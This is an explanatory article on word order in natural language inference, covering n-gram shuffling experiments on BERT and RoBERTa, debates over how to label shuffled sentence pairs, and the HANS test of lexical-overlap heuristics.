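# Shuffling word n-grams in natural language inference

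## Natural language inference, word order and n-gram shuffling

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram shuffling means cutting a sentence into such runs and putting them in random order. The result has the same words as the original but usually not the same meaning. Since about 2020, researchers have fed shuffled sentences to NLI models, at first to test how much the models' answers depend on word order, and later also to train better models.

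### The task and its datasets

The three possible labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their writers an example of each for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
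- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The standard for inference is everyday judgement rather than proof. Annotators had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, given the premise and general knowledge of the world. Contradiction also depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both describe the same sinking.

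This work produced SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has 570,152 pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers who saw only the captions wrote the hypotheses, one for each label. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the gold label is the one that at least three of the five people picked. Individual annotators matched the gold label 89% of the time, so a model that scores around 90% is close to the limit set by noise in the labels.

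*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its writers followed nearly the same procedure as SNLI's, but the premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. The premises are also longer, averaging 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so papers report separate "matched" and "mismatched" scores.

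The third dataset, ANLI, is adversarial. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed writers a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would get wrong. They ran three rounds against successively stronger models and collected 162,865 training pairs. The test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and for which other people confirmed the writer's label. A model that scored 90.8% on matched MNLI scored 31.1% on ANLI, slightly below chance. ANLI is therefore often used to check whether a model has learned the task or a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

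### BERT, RoBERTa and bag-of-words models

Most of the shuffling experiments used BERT, RoBERTa or closely related models. These are transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) and, in each layer, update each vector with information from the others. The updating step is called attention.

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from unlabeled text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on labeled examples of a single task. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as one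 sequence, with a special marker in front and a separator between them. A small added layer uses the marker's final vector to compute a probability for each of the three labels.

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with better training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design, dropped the training task that used two passages, and trained for longer on up to 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on matched MNLI, and RoBERTa exceeded 90%. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so findings about them may not hold for current models.

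How does such a model know where a word stands? BERT's input for each token is the sum of three vectors: one for the token itself, one for which of the two sentences it belongs to, and one for its position in the sequence. The position vector is essential, because attention of this kind takes no account of order. It scores each pair of tokens by what they are and not by where they are. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, puts the consequence in one line. Let X be the list of input vectors without positions, P any reordering of the list, and T the transformer. Then

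T(PX) = P T(X).

Without position vectors, reordering a transformer's input reorders its output in the same way and changes nothing else. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves this layer by layer. If a layer's input is reordered, its attention scores are reordered too, so the next layer receives the same vectors in a new order. In a BERT classifier without position vectors, shuffling the words within each sentence would therefore not affect the final vector of the marker in front, so the label would always stay the same.

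Position vectors let the model use word order, but it doesn't have to. Fine-tuning rewards correct labels, so if the words alone usually indicate the label, a model can do well while making little use of their order. Experiments are needed to determine whether BERT and related models do this.

A bag-of-words model is a natural baseline because its answer depends on which words occur, not on their order. Williams and colleagues tested a simple version that adds up the word vectors in each sentence and classifies the pair from the two sums. It reached 80.6% accuracy on SNLI and 64.8% on matched MNLI, well above the about 35% expected from always giving the most frequent label.

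A transformer can also be turned into a bag-of-words model. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed the position vectors from RoBERTa during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on matched MNLI fell from 86% to 63%. The 23-point drop probably overstates how much of the task needs word order. A RoBERTa with position vectors but no pretraining scored 66%, so the model without position vectors seems to have gained little from pretraining.

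As Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) explain in *UnNatural Language Inference*, a strict bag-of-words model gives every shuffle of a pair the same label it gave the original, so shuffling never changes whether its answer is right.

### What word order does in English

English nouns have no endings to mark who acts and who is acted on, so readers mostly rely on word order to tell. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, note that the usual order of subject, verb and object carries meaning. "The doctor called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the doctor" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. The label is neutral when one is the premise and the other is the hypothesis.

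Word order also determines what a negation applies to. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, use the pair "Jon speaks but Bob does not" and "Bob speaks but Jon does not". A random shuffle of the first sentence can produce the second, which contradicts it. If the first sentence is the premise and "Jon speaks" is the hypothesis, this shuffle changes the relation from entailment to contradiction.

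Word order also shows which clause a word belongs to. "The girl who won smiled at the boy" entails that the girl won. "The girl smiled at the boy who won" uses the same eight words but neither entails nor contradicts that claim.

In all these cases the reordered sentence is still good English with a definite meaning. Most random shuffles, however, produce a string that is not a sentence, and researchers disagree about whether a pair containing such a string has a correct label.

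### The shuffling procedure

The basic recipe is short:

1. Split the sentence into words at the spaces.
2. Choose a block length n and cut the words into consecutive blocks of n.
3. If the number of words is not a multiple of n, keep the remaining words as one shorter block.
4. Put all the blocks, including the short one, in random order. Leave the order inside each block alone.
5. Do the same to the other sentence of the pair, separately.
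6. Pass the result to the model.

Puli and colleagues make sure the short block can land anywhere, since otherwise the last words of the original would always stay last. They also shuffle before the model's own preprocessing. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces and splits rarer words into several of them, so shuffling after the split would scatter word fragments and destroy the sentence's vocabulary as well as its order. The premise and hypothesis are shuffled separately, so each word stays in its own sentence. Lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, therefore stays the same.

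The table shows the effect of block length on an eight-word question from *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020), "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" The first three shuffles come from that paper, and the fourth applies the same rule to longer blocks. The last column counts the pairs of neighboring words that are certain to stay together because they are in the same block.

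| Block length | Blocks | Possible orders | Example | Neighboring pairs sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40,320 | marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung? | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | smoking marijuana lung cancer give you How can? | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking? | 5 of 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | give you lung cancer How can smoking marijuana? | 6 of 7 |

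Splitting this question into blocks of four allows only two orders, one of which is the original, so an unrestricted random shuffle would leave it unchanged half the time. Hypotheses in SNLI average about eight words, so shuffling them in blocks of four disturbs them mildly, while shuffling single words disturbs them severely.

### How studies differ

Papers that speak of shuffling do not all do the same thing, and their numbers are not always comparable.

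The studies differ in how much a shuffle must change the sentence. Pham and colleagues, like Al-Negheimish and colleagues, reshuffle only until the sentence differs from the original. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues shuffle single words and allow none to keep its original position. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) reshuffle until no two adjacent words of the original are still adjacent in the same order. This rule excludes some shuffles that Sinha and colleagues' rule allows, such as moving the last word of a sentence to the front, which changes every word's position but leaves nearly all the phrases intact.

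These rules probably matter little for long sentences. Whatever the sentence length, a free shuffle of single words leaves on average one word in its old place and about one neighboring pair intact, which is negligible in a sentence of 22 words but not in one of six. *UnNatural Language Inference* also leaves out any premise-hypothesis pair with a sentence of five words or fewer, because such sentences have too few distinct shuffles. That removes a good part of SNLI, where hypotheses cluster around seven words.

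Splitting a sentence at the spaces leaves the final period or question mark attached to the last word. Shuffling can then move the mark into the middle of the string, where it shows which word came last. Pham et al. and Al-Negheimish et al. keep the final mark at the end.

Studies also differ in what they shuffle. Puli and colleagues shuffle both the premise and the hypothesis, as does the main experiment in *UnNatural Language Inference*. Gupta and colleagues change only one of the two texts. Pham and colleagues also reorder only one sentence per example. In RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset, they reorder the hypothesis because the premises are whole paragraphs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues test shuffled premises and shuffled hypotheses separately. Shuffling only one text is a milder test because the model can still compare the shuffled words with an intact text.

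The way sentences are cut into n-grams also varies. In their pretraining experiments, Sinha and colleagues pick a random starting point, join the next n words into a block, and repeat until no run of n free words remains. The program then shuffles the blocks together with the leftover single words. With n = 4, this method splits a six-word sentence into one block and two single words, while the basic left-to-right method splits it into a block of four and a block of two.

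## What label a shuffled pair should have

To score a model on shuffled pairs, a researcher has to decide which label counts as correct. The original pair has a gold label, but the annotators who chose it never saw the shuffled version.

### All the orders of one sentence

Take again the premise "Jon speaks but Bob does not", from Puli and colleagues, which entails the hypothesis "Jon speaks". The premise has six different words, so they can stand in 6! = 720 orders, and very few of these are readable. A generous count, which ignores capital letters and accepts old-fashioned phrasing such as "speaks not", finds eight:

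| Order of the premise | Label for "Jon speaks" |
|---|---|
| Jon speaks but Bob does not (original) | entailment |
| Bob does not but Jon speaks | entailment |
| Jon does but Bob speaks not | entailment |
| Bob speaks not but Jon does | entailment |
| Bob speaks but Jon does not | contradiction |
| Jon does not but Bob speaks | contradiction |
| Bob does but Jon speaks not | contradiction |
| Jon speaks not but Bob does | contradiction |

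Only the original and "Bob speaks but Jon does not" are ordinary modern English. The labels split evenly because swapping the two names turns any readable order into another with the opposite label. The remaining 712 orders, about 99% of the total, are strings like "not Bob but speaks does Jon". A reader willing to add punctuation could make sense of a few more, such as "But Jon speaks; Bob does not".

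A random shuffle can keep the label, flip it, or produce a string to which no label clearly applies. The third result is by far the most common when the shuffle moves single words. Readable orders are probably even rarer for longer sentences.

The symmetry between the names also makes the original label impossible to recover from the shuffled sentence. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" and "Bob speaks but Jon does not" have the same 720 orders, and a free shuffle of either sentence produces each order with the same probability. If someone picks one of the two at random and shuffles it, no person or model could do better than 50% at guessing whether the original label was entailment or contradiction.

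Stricter shuffling rules change these counts. *UnNatural Language Inference* lets no word keep its original position, which leaves 265 orders, and the only readable one is "Bob does not but Jon speaks". *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* lets no two neighboring words stay together in their original order, which leaves 309 orders, and the only readable one is "Bob speaks not but Jon does". Both sentences keep the entailment, so shuffling under either rule cannot flip this label. Swapping only the two names breaks both rules because the other four words stay where they were.

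Shuffling in blocks gives a different picture. Blocks of two words ("Jon speaks", "but Bob", "does not") have six orders:

- Jon speaks but Bob does not
- Jon speaks does not but Bob
- but Bob Jon speaks does not
- but Bob does not Jon speaks
- does not Jon speaks but Bob
- does not but Bob Jon speaks

Blocks of three words have only two orders, the original and "Bob does not Jon speaks but". Neither set contains "Bob speaks but Jon does not", since "Jon" and "speaks" always share a block. "Bob does not Jon speaks but" is ungrammatical, but it still suggests that Jon is the one who speaks. The two-word hypothesis fits in a single block, so shuffling doesn't change it.

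Larger blocks therefore tend to preserve more of the meaning, but shuffling them can still reverse it. For example, splitting "The doctor called the lawyer" into blocks of two words gives "The doctor", "called the" and "lawyer". In reverse order, these read "lawyer called the The doctor", which most readers would take to mean that the lawyer made the call.

### Which answer is right

Gupta and colleagues hold that a shuffled pair has no correct label. They call shuffling a destructive transformation, meaning that none of the task's labels can apply to the changed input. Formally, if f is the function that gives every valid input x its correct label, a transformation π is destructive if f(π(x)) is undefined.

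They argue that a shuffled hypothesis makes no claim, so the premise can neither support it nor rule it out. They also reject the neutral label, because a neutral hypothesis is a sentence that might be true and a shuffled string is usually not a sentence. On this view, a reliable model would choose a label at random with low confidence, or reject the input if it could. Al-Negheimish and colleagues later also treated shuffled input as invalid.

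Sinha and colleagues, in *UnNatural Language Inference*, start from a similar position. In the branch of semantics that they draw on, understanding a sentence means knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. A heavily shuffled string has no such truth conditions, so it cannot entail or contradict anything, and they call the task "technically undefined" on shuffled pairs. But a classifier with three labels still has to output something. They describe three hypothetical models:

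- Model A always answers neutral.
- Model B gives all three labels equal odds.
- Model C gives the same label that it gave the unshuffled pair.

The argument for always answering neutral on shuffled pairs is that neutral is the closest available label to "the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true". It is also a cautious default, since a program that checks whether a document supports a claim should not report support when the document is garbled. The drawback is that a confident "neutral" doesn't show whether the model detected the garbling or classified two intact sentences as unrelated.

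Giving each label equal odds avoids this problem, because low confidence signals that something is wrong. A reader who tries and fails to understand the string has no reason to prefer one label. Sinha and colleagues seem to favor this response, since they write that an ideal model "would be ambivalent about randomized ungrammatical sentences". Gupta and colleagues' reliable model would also give equal odds, but they think there is no correct label to find, whereas Model B gives equal odds because it fails to find one.

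However, equal odds can waste information. In the Jon and Bob example, all eight readable orders either entail or contradict "Jon speaks". A reader who knows that the string came from a sensible sentence could rule out neutral and split the odds between the other two labels.

Overall accuracy cannot distinguish Model A from Model B. The three labels are about equally common in the main datasets, so both models would match the gold label about a third of the time. Telling them apart requires looking at their confidence or their accuracy on each label.

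Sinha and colleagues present Model C as the unprincipled option, a model that treats shuffled sentences as if nobody had shuffled them. There is still a case for keeping the original label. In one of their examples, the shuffled hypothesis is "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and the shuffled premise contains "boats", "within", "feet", "bars" and "restaurants". Most readers would guess that the premise puts the boats near the bars and that the pair is an entailment. It is hard to call that guess a mistake, since it is correct for the original pair.

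*When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) offers a general reason why such guesses can work, which is that word order often repeats information that readers can also get from other cues, such as case endings. The researchers measured how much information a scrambled sentence retains about the original and found that language models' predictions changed less when the order had added little. Predictions almost always stayed the same on movie-review sentiment, but on RTE, the small inference dataset, agreement with the original prediction fell to near chance when the order was informative. These results don't settle what models should do, but they suggest that inference is one of the tasks where guessing from the words is riskier.

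People sometimes ignore word order too. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers did so when one interpretation was much more plausible than the others. Boats can be near bars, and bars are rarely "within feet" of anything in a way that would change the answer. With Jon and Bob, the two interpretations are equally plausible, so readers can't use plausibility to choose between them.

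One objection to using the original label is that scrambled sentences often have several valid reorderings, as Kang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*. They built their test from fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean because these have only one accepted order. In inference, whether a string is reordered as "books and pencils" or "pencils and books" rarely affects the label. The ambiguity matters only when the plausible reorderings lead to different labels, as they do with Jon and Bob.

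Much of the disagreement seems to come from confusing two questions. The first is whether the shuffled pair itself has a label. Most single-word shuffles don't, and Gupta and colleagues' position looks right on this question. The second is what label the original pair had, and the words are often good evidence of that. Even a simple bag-of-words model, which shuffling cannot affect, labels well over half of MNLI correctly. So Gupta and colleagues go too far when they write that shuffling erases any informative signal. Shuffling erases most of what the sentence asserts but leaves clues to the label, some of which come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

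The term "accuracy" is therefore misleading for shuffled pairs, where it normally means agreement with the gold label. A high score shows that a model can guess the original label from what remains, but not that its answers are correct for the shuffled text, which in many cases has no correct answer. A low score is not necessarily good either, because a model could get one by confidently giving wrong labels.

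### How people judge shuffled sentences

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their transformations make sentences meaningless. They took 100 sentences from each of nine transformations and 900 untouched sentences, asked three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to classify each one as valid or invalid, and used the majority label. Workers classified 94% of the shuffled sentences as invalid, compared with 8% of the untouched ones. The figure was also 94% when the words were sorted alphabetically, and 96% when their order was reversed.

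Workers were to choose "invalid" only if a text was both unnatural and incomprehensible. Each batch of five contained a sentence that graduate students had already classified, and the researchers threw out the batch if the worker got it wrong. This is fairly good evidence that shuffling single words usually makes a sentence invalid, at least when no words that were originally adjacent stay together. But workers judged each sentence in isolation, and in an inference task the other sentence of the pair is on the same topic and may help a reader guess what the shuffled one meant.

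In a second, more direct test, workers labeled 450 altered MNLI pairs, 50 for each transformation, by "reconstructing the inputs to the best of their abilities", as instructed. Their majority answer matched the original label for 35% of these pairs, close to the 33% expected from guessing, compared with 77% for 50 unaltered pairs.

This figure is easy to over-read because it pools all nine transformations, and only sorting, reversing and shuffling keep exactly the words of the original sentence. The others change the words, for example by deleting half the words, replacing them with random ones, or reducing the hypothesis to a single word copied from the premise. If workers were at chance on the 300 pairs with changed words, they would have scored about 38% on the 150 where only the order changed. If they were below chance on those 300, which is possible when the hypothesis has changed, their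 score on the reordered pairs would have been higher still.

The workers also scored only 77% on unaltered pairs, well below the 92% or so that Sinha and colleagues cite for people on MNLI. When workers classified altered movie reviews as positive or negative, they scored 49%, about the same as chance (50%). That is surprisingly low, since a reordered review still contains words like "best". Transformations that removed or replaced words may explain much of it, or some workers may have put little effort into text that looked like nonsense.

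### Two experts on 200 shuffled pairs

Sinha and colleagues used experts instead of crowd workers. Two people with experience in NLI, one of them a linguist, labeled 200 pairs from matched MNLI with the words in each sentence shuffled. RoBERTa-large had labeled the original versions of 100 of these pairs correctly and those of the other 100 incorrectly. The table shows how often each expert chose the gold label.

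| | All 200 pairs | Model right on the original | Model wrong on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 58% | 65% | 52% |
| Expert Y | 38% | 41% | 35% |

Expert X was clearly above chance, which confirms that a person can recover many labels without the word order. Expert Y's 38% is compatible with guessing, since the margin of error is about six points. X's macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, was only 45%, so X probably did much better on some labels than on others.

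Both experts did better on pairs whose originals the model had labeled correctly. Sinha and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that high word overlap hints at the label. It could also mean that the originals the model got wrong were harder or had doubtful gold labels. With 100 pairs in each group, the margins of error are around nine or ten points, so the gap is uncertain.

The paper also concludes that the experts performed much worse than RoBERTa, but the sample cannot support this. The researchers used only shuffled pairs to which RoBERTa-large had assigned the gold label, even when it had mislabeled the original pair, so its score on the 200 pairs was 100% by construction. If they had instead kept only shuffles that Expert X labeled correctly, X would have scored 100% and RoBERTa would probably have scored less. Ranking people against the model would require shuffles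 chosen without regard to the model's or the experts' answers, and preferably more than two people.

### How much people can reconstruct

Research on how the brain processes language gives a better idea of how the amount of scrambling matters, though it doesn't use inference pairs. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) scrambled 12-word English sentences by repeatedly swapping a random word with its neighbor, then asked 76 people to rate how natural the results were on a seven-point scale. A single swap lowered the average rating by about two points, and seven swaps by a little over four.

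Another 180 people tried to rebuild the original sentences, with no time limit. The regression estimates imply that a typical participant succeeded about 85% of the time after one swap and a little over half the time after seven. In the hardest version, which placed related words as far apart as possible, the rate was about 20%. These rates somewhat overstate success because the analysis left out answers of the wrong length, which made up 34% of responses in the hardest version.

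Seven swaps move only about four of the 12 words, so they are much milder than a full shuffle. A random shuffle of single words probably falls between the seven-swap version and the hardest one. MNLI premises are usually longer than 12 words, so rebuilding them should be harder, but a reader can often guess the label without rebuilding the whole sentence.

In *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) used some of the same sentences but revealed them one word at a time. Participants could drag the words into a better order after each new one appeared. The 72 people included in the analysis could get sentences with local swaps close to grammatical, even when there were seven swaps. They did much worse when related words were far apart, and about as badly when the whole sentence ran backward.

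In the backward sentences, every word keeps its original neighbors, but on the opposite sides. English readers evidently need related words to be in the right order as well as close together. N-gram shuffling preserves both within each block, although it can move the blocks a long way. Neither study tested it, but people would probably recover more from a sentence shuffled in blocks of three than from one shuffled word by word.

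## HANS: same words, different order, different answer

Shuffling usually turns a sentence into a string with no clear label, which makes it hard to say whether a model's answer is wrong. A cleaner test of word order rearranges the words into another grammatical sentence with a known label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced such a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Every word of a HANS hypothesis also occurs in its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, labeled nearly all of the hypotheses as entailments.

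Although HANS contains no shuffled text, it suggests a simple reason why shuffling might not change a model's answer. The answer may depend mainly on lexical overlap, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

### The three heuristics

The test targets three heuristics that a model could learn from MNLI. They often give the right label, but none is a valid rule of inference.

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
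- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it.

The table gives a pair for which each heuristic works and one for which it fails.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the doctor. | entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | non-entailment |
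| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | entailment |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | non-entailment |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | entailment |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | non-entailment |

"The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run of words in its premise, but it is not a grammatical unit there because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". "The actor slept" is a complete clause in its premise, but "if" leaves open whether it is true. The heuristics are nested because every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. To keep the three separate, McCoy and colleagues used no unbroken runs of the premise as lexical-overlap hypotheses and no constituents as subsequence hypotheses.

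### How the test set works

For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed pairs. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". They filled each of the 30 templates in 1,000 ways, which gave 30,000 pairs.

The researchers chose the vocabulary for HANS so that plausibility would not reveal the answer. A pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would be too easy, since books don't read. In HANS, doctors, lawyers and actors can all pay, visit or advise one another. Some templates also require knowing that a verb can take a whole clause, as in "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer". The researchers used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each required construction in the MNLI training data.

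HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the distinction between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these pairs. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so the reversed claim is neutral. But a reader could also take the first sentence to imply that only the judge helped, which makes the reversed claim a contradiction.

A model trained on MNLI outputs one of three labels, so its answers have to be converted to the two that HANS uses, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first can give a different answer. If a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, the first method returns entailment, while the second returns non-entailment with 60%.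 The two methods gave nearly the same results because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, with 100% on the entailed pairs and 0% on the others. An overall score near 50% doesn't show whether a model guesses at random or follows a heuristic, so the two halves need separate scores.

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but not very hard. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%. Mechanical Turk workers who answered every control question correctly scored 76%. They did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so word overlap doesn't seem to have caused their mistakes.

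### Why shuffling leaves overlap unchanged

Take the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The hypothesis has five words: the, doctor, paid, the, actor. Ignoring capital letters, all five occur in the premise, so

lexical overlap = 5 / 5 = 100%.

"The actor paid the doctor" has the same five words, and its overlap is also 100%. The premise entails this sentence but not the other one, so overlap does not distinguish them.

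Shuffling the premise into "actor by the paid was doctor The" and the hypothesis into "paid actor The the doctor" leaves the overlap at 5/5, because all five words of the hypothesis still occur in the premise. The same is true of every other shuffle of either sentence, so a model that relied on overlap alone, like a bag-of-words model, could not detect a shuffle.

The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to be adjacent and in the right order. Of the 720 ways to order the six words of "The senator near the lawyer danced", only 48, or one in 15, contain "the lawyer danced". If the shuffle moves blocks of two words, two of the six possible orders contain it. If it moves blocks of three, both orders do, because "the lawyer danced" is itself a block. A model that used this heuristic would therefore often change its answer when single words are shuffled, and less often when longer blocks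 are.

### BERT's results and their likely cause

MNLI gives a model good reason to adopt the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which each one applies:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

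Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in only one of the sentences means contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702, or about 0.03% of the training data, as evidence that word order matters when all the words match.

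These counts include only pairs with complete overlap, which make up 0.6% of MNLI. A model could also learn a looser rule from the rest of the data, for example that more overlap makes entailment more likely, but the counts don't measure this.

BERT scores as expected for a model that follows the heuristics. The table compares it with Decomposable Attention, an older bag-of-words model that matches words between the two sentences.

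| Heuristic | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs | Bag-of-words, entailed pairs | Bag-of-words, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 99% | 1% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 97% | 3% |

BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs and the bag-of-words model scored 72%, but BERT was only slightly better on HANS.

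BERT's few successes were unevenly distributed. It got 39% right on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On passive premises, it scored 100% when the hypothesis was entailed and 0% when it was not. A bag-of-words model that always answers "entailment" for these passive pairs would get the same scores.

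McCoy and colleagues think it more likely that BERT failed because training on MNLI did not teach it to use information about who did what to whom than because it could not represent that information. They cite earlier work in which the same pretrained BERT did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, a task that requires distinguishing subjects from objects.

### Large differences between training runs

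BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects was partly due to chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the small added classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%.

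| Type of non-entailed pair | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Premise with a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Premise with two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The general finding still holds, since even the best run was barely above chance on the group as a whole. But "BERT ignores word order" is too strong, because some runs got two thirds of the swapped pairs right. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models as two groups, one that used syntax with some success and one that behaved much like a bag-of-words model.

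Choosing the run with the best MNLI score doesn't help find one that does well on HANS. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar experiment with the larger version of BERT. The researchers pretrained it five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, which is compatible with no relation. The pretraining seed also seemed to affect HANS scores.

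This makes single-run comparisons on HANS unreliable. If one training method scores 20% on the non-entailed overlap pairs and another scores 40%, the difference could easily be due to the seeds. Scores still vary widely in *UNMASK* (2026). BERT with ordinary training scored 9.5% on these pairs, with a reported spread of 9.8 points. A method for removing shortcuts raised the average over three runs to 54.3%, with a spread of 18.9 points.

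### Training on pairs with swapped roles

If MNLI has too few examples that show why word order matters, adding some should help. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, tried this before HANS existed. They rewrote entailed hypotheses from SNLI in the passive, once with the original roles and once with the roles swapped. "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", which is still entailed, and "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which they labeled a contradiction.

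Three models trained on ordinary SNLI got only 1% to 5% of the reversed sentences right. After training with the new pairs, a recurrent network reached 98% and a transformer 99%. The third model, Decomposable Attention, got 50% because it cannot distinguish a passive sentence from its reversal.

The two successful models learned less than their near-perfect scores suggest. Many of the reversed sentences are implausible, such as one in which an umbrella uses a woman, so a model can reject them without reading the premise. Kim and colleagues checked this by testing a model that was given only the hypothesis, and it classified 96% of the reversed sentences correctly. They then swapped people's names, as in "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name", where both versions are plausible. The hypothesis-only model got 16% of these right. The transformer improved from 0% to 75% and the recurrent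 network from 3% to 62%. These results are more convincing, although the test had only 69 pairs.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MNLI, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in every category. Since the new pairs came from the same templates as the test, BERT could have just learned the templates. To check, they left some templates out of training and tested on those. BERT got all the swapped-subject pairs right without training on that template, but it got 0% on entailed passives. The passives left in its training data were all non-entailed, so it had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

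A more informative experiment used far fewer pairs and did not copy the HANS templates. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) automatically swapped the subject and object of MNLI hypotheses. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became a hypothesis that doesn't follow. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount.

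With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. On swapped subjects and objects, 101 pairs were enough for 53% and 405 for 100%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the new pairs did not contain:

- on premises with a relative clause, from 33% to 83%
- on premises with a prepositional phrase, from 41% to 89%

This is good evidence that BERT already had much of the necessary grammar and that training on MNLI did little to encourage its use. BERT could hardly have learned the other constructions from scratch using a few hundred examples of one.

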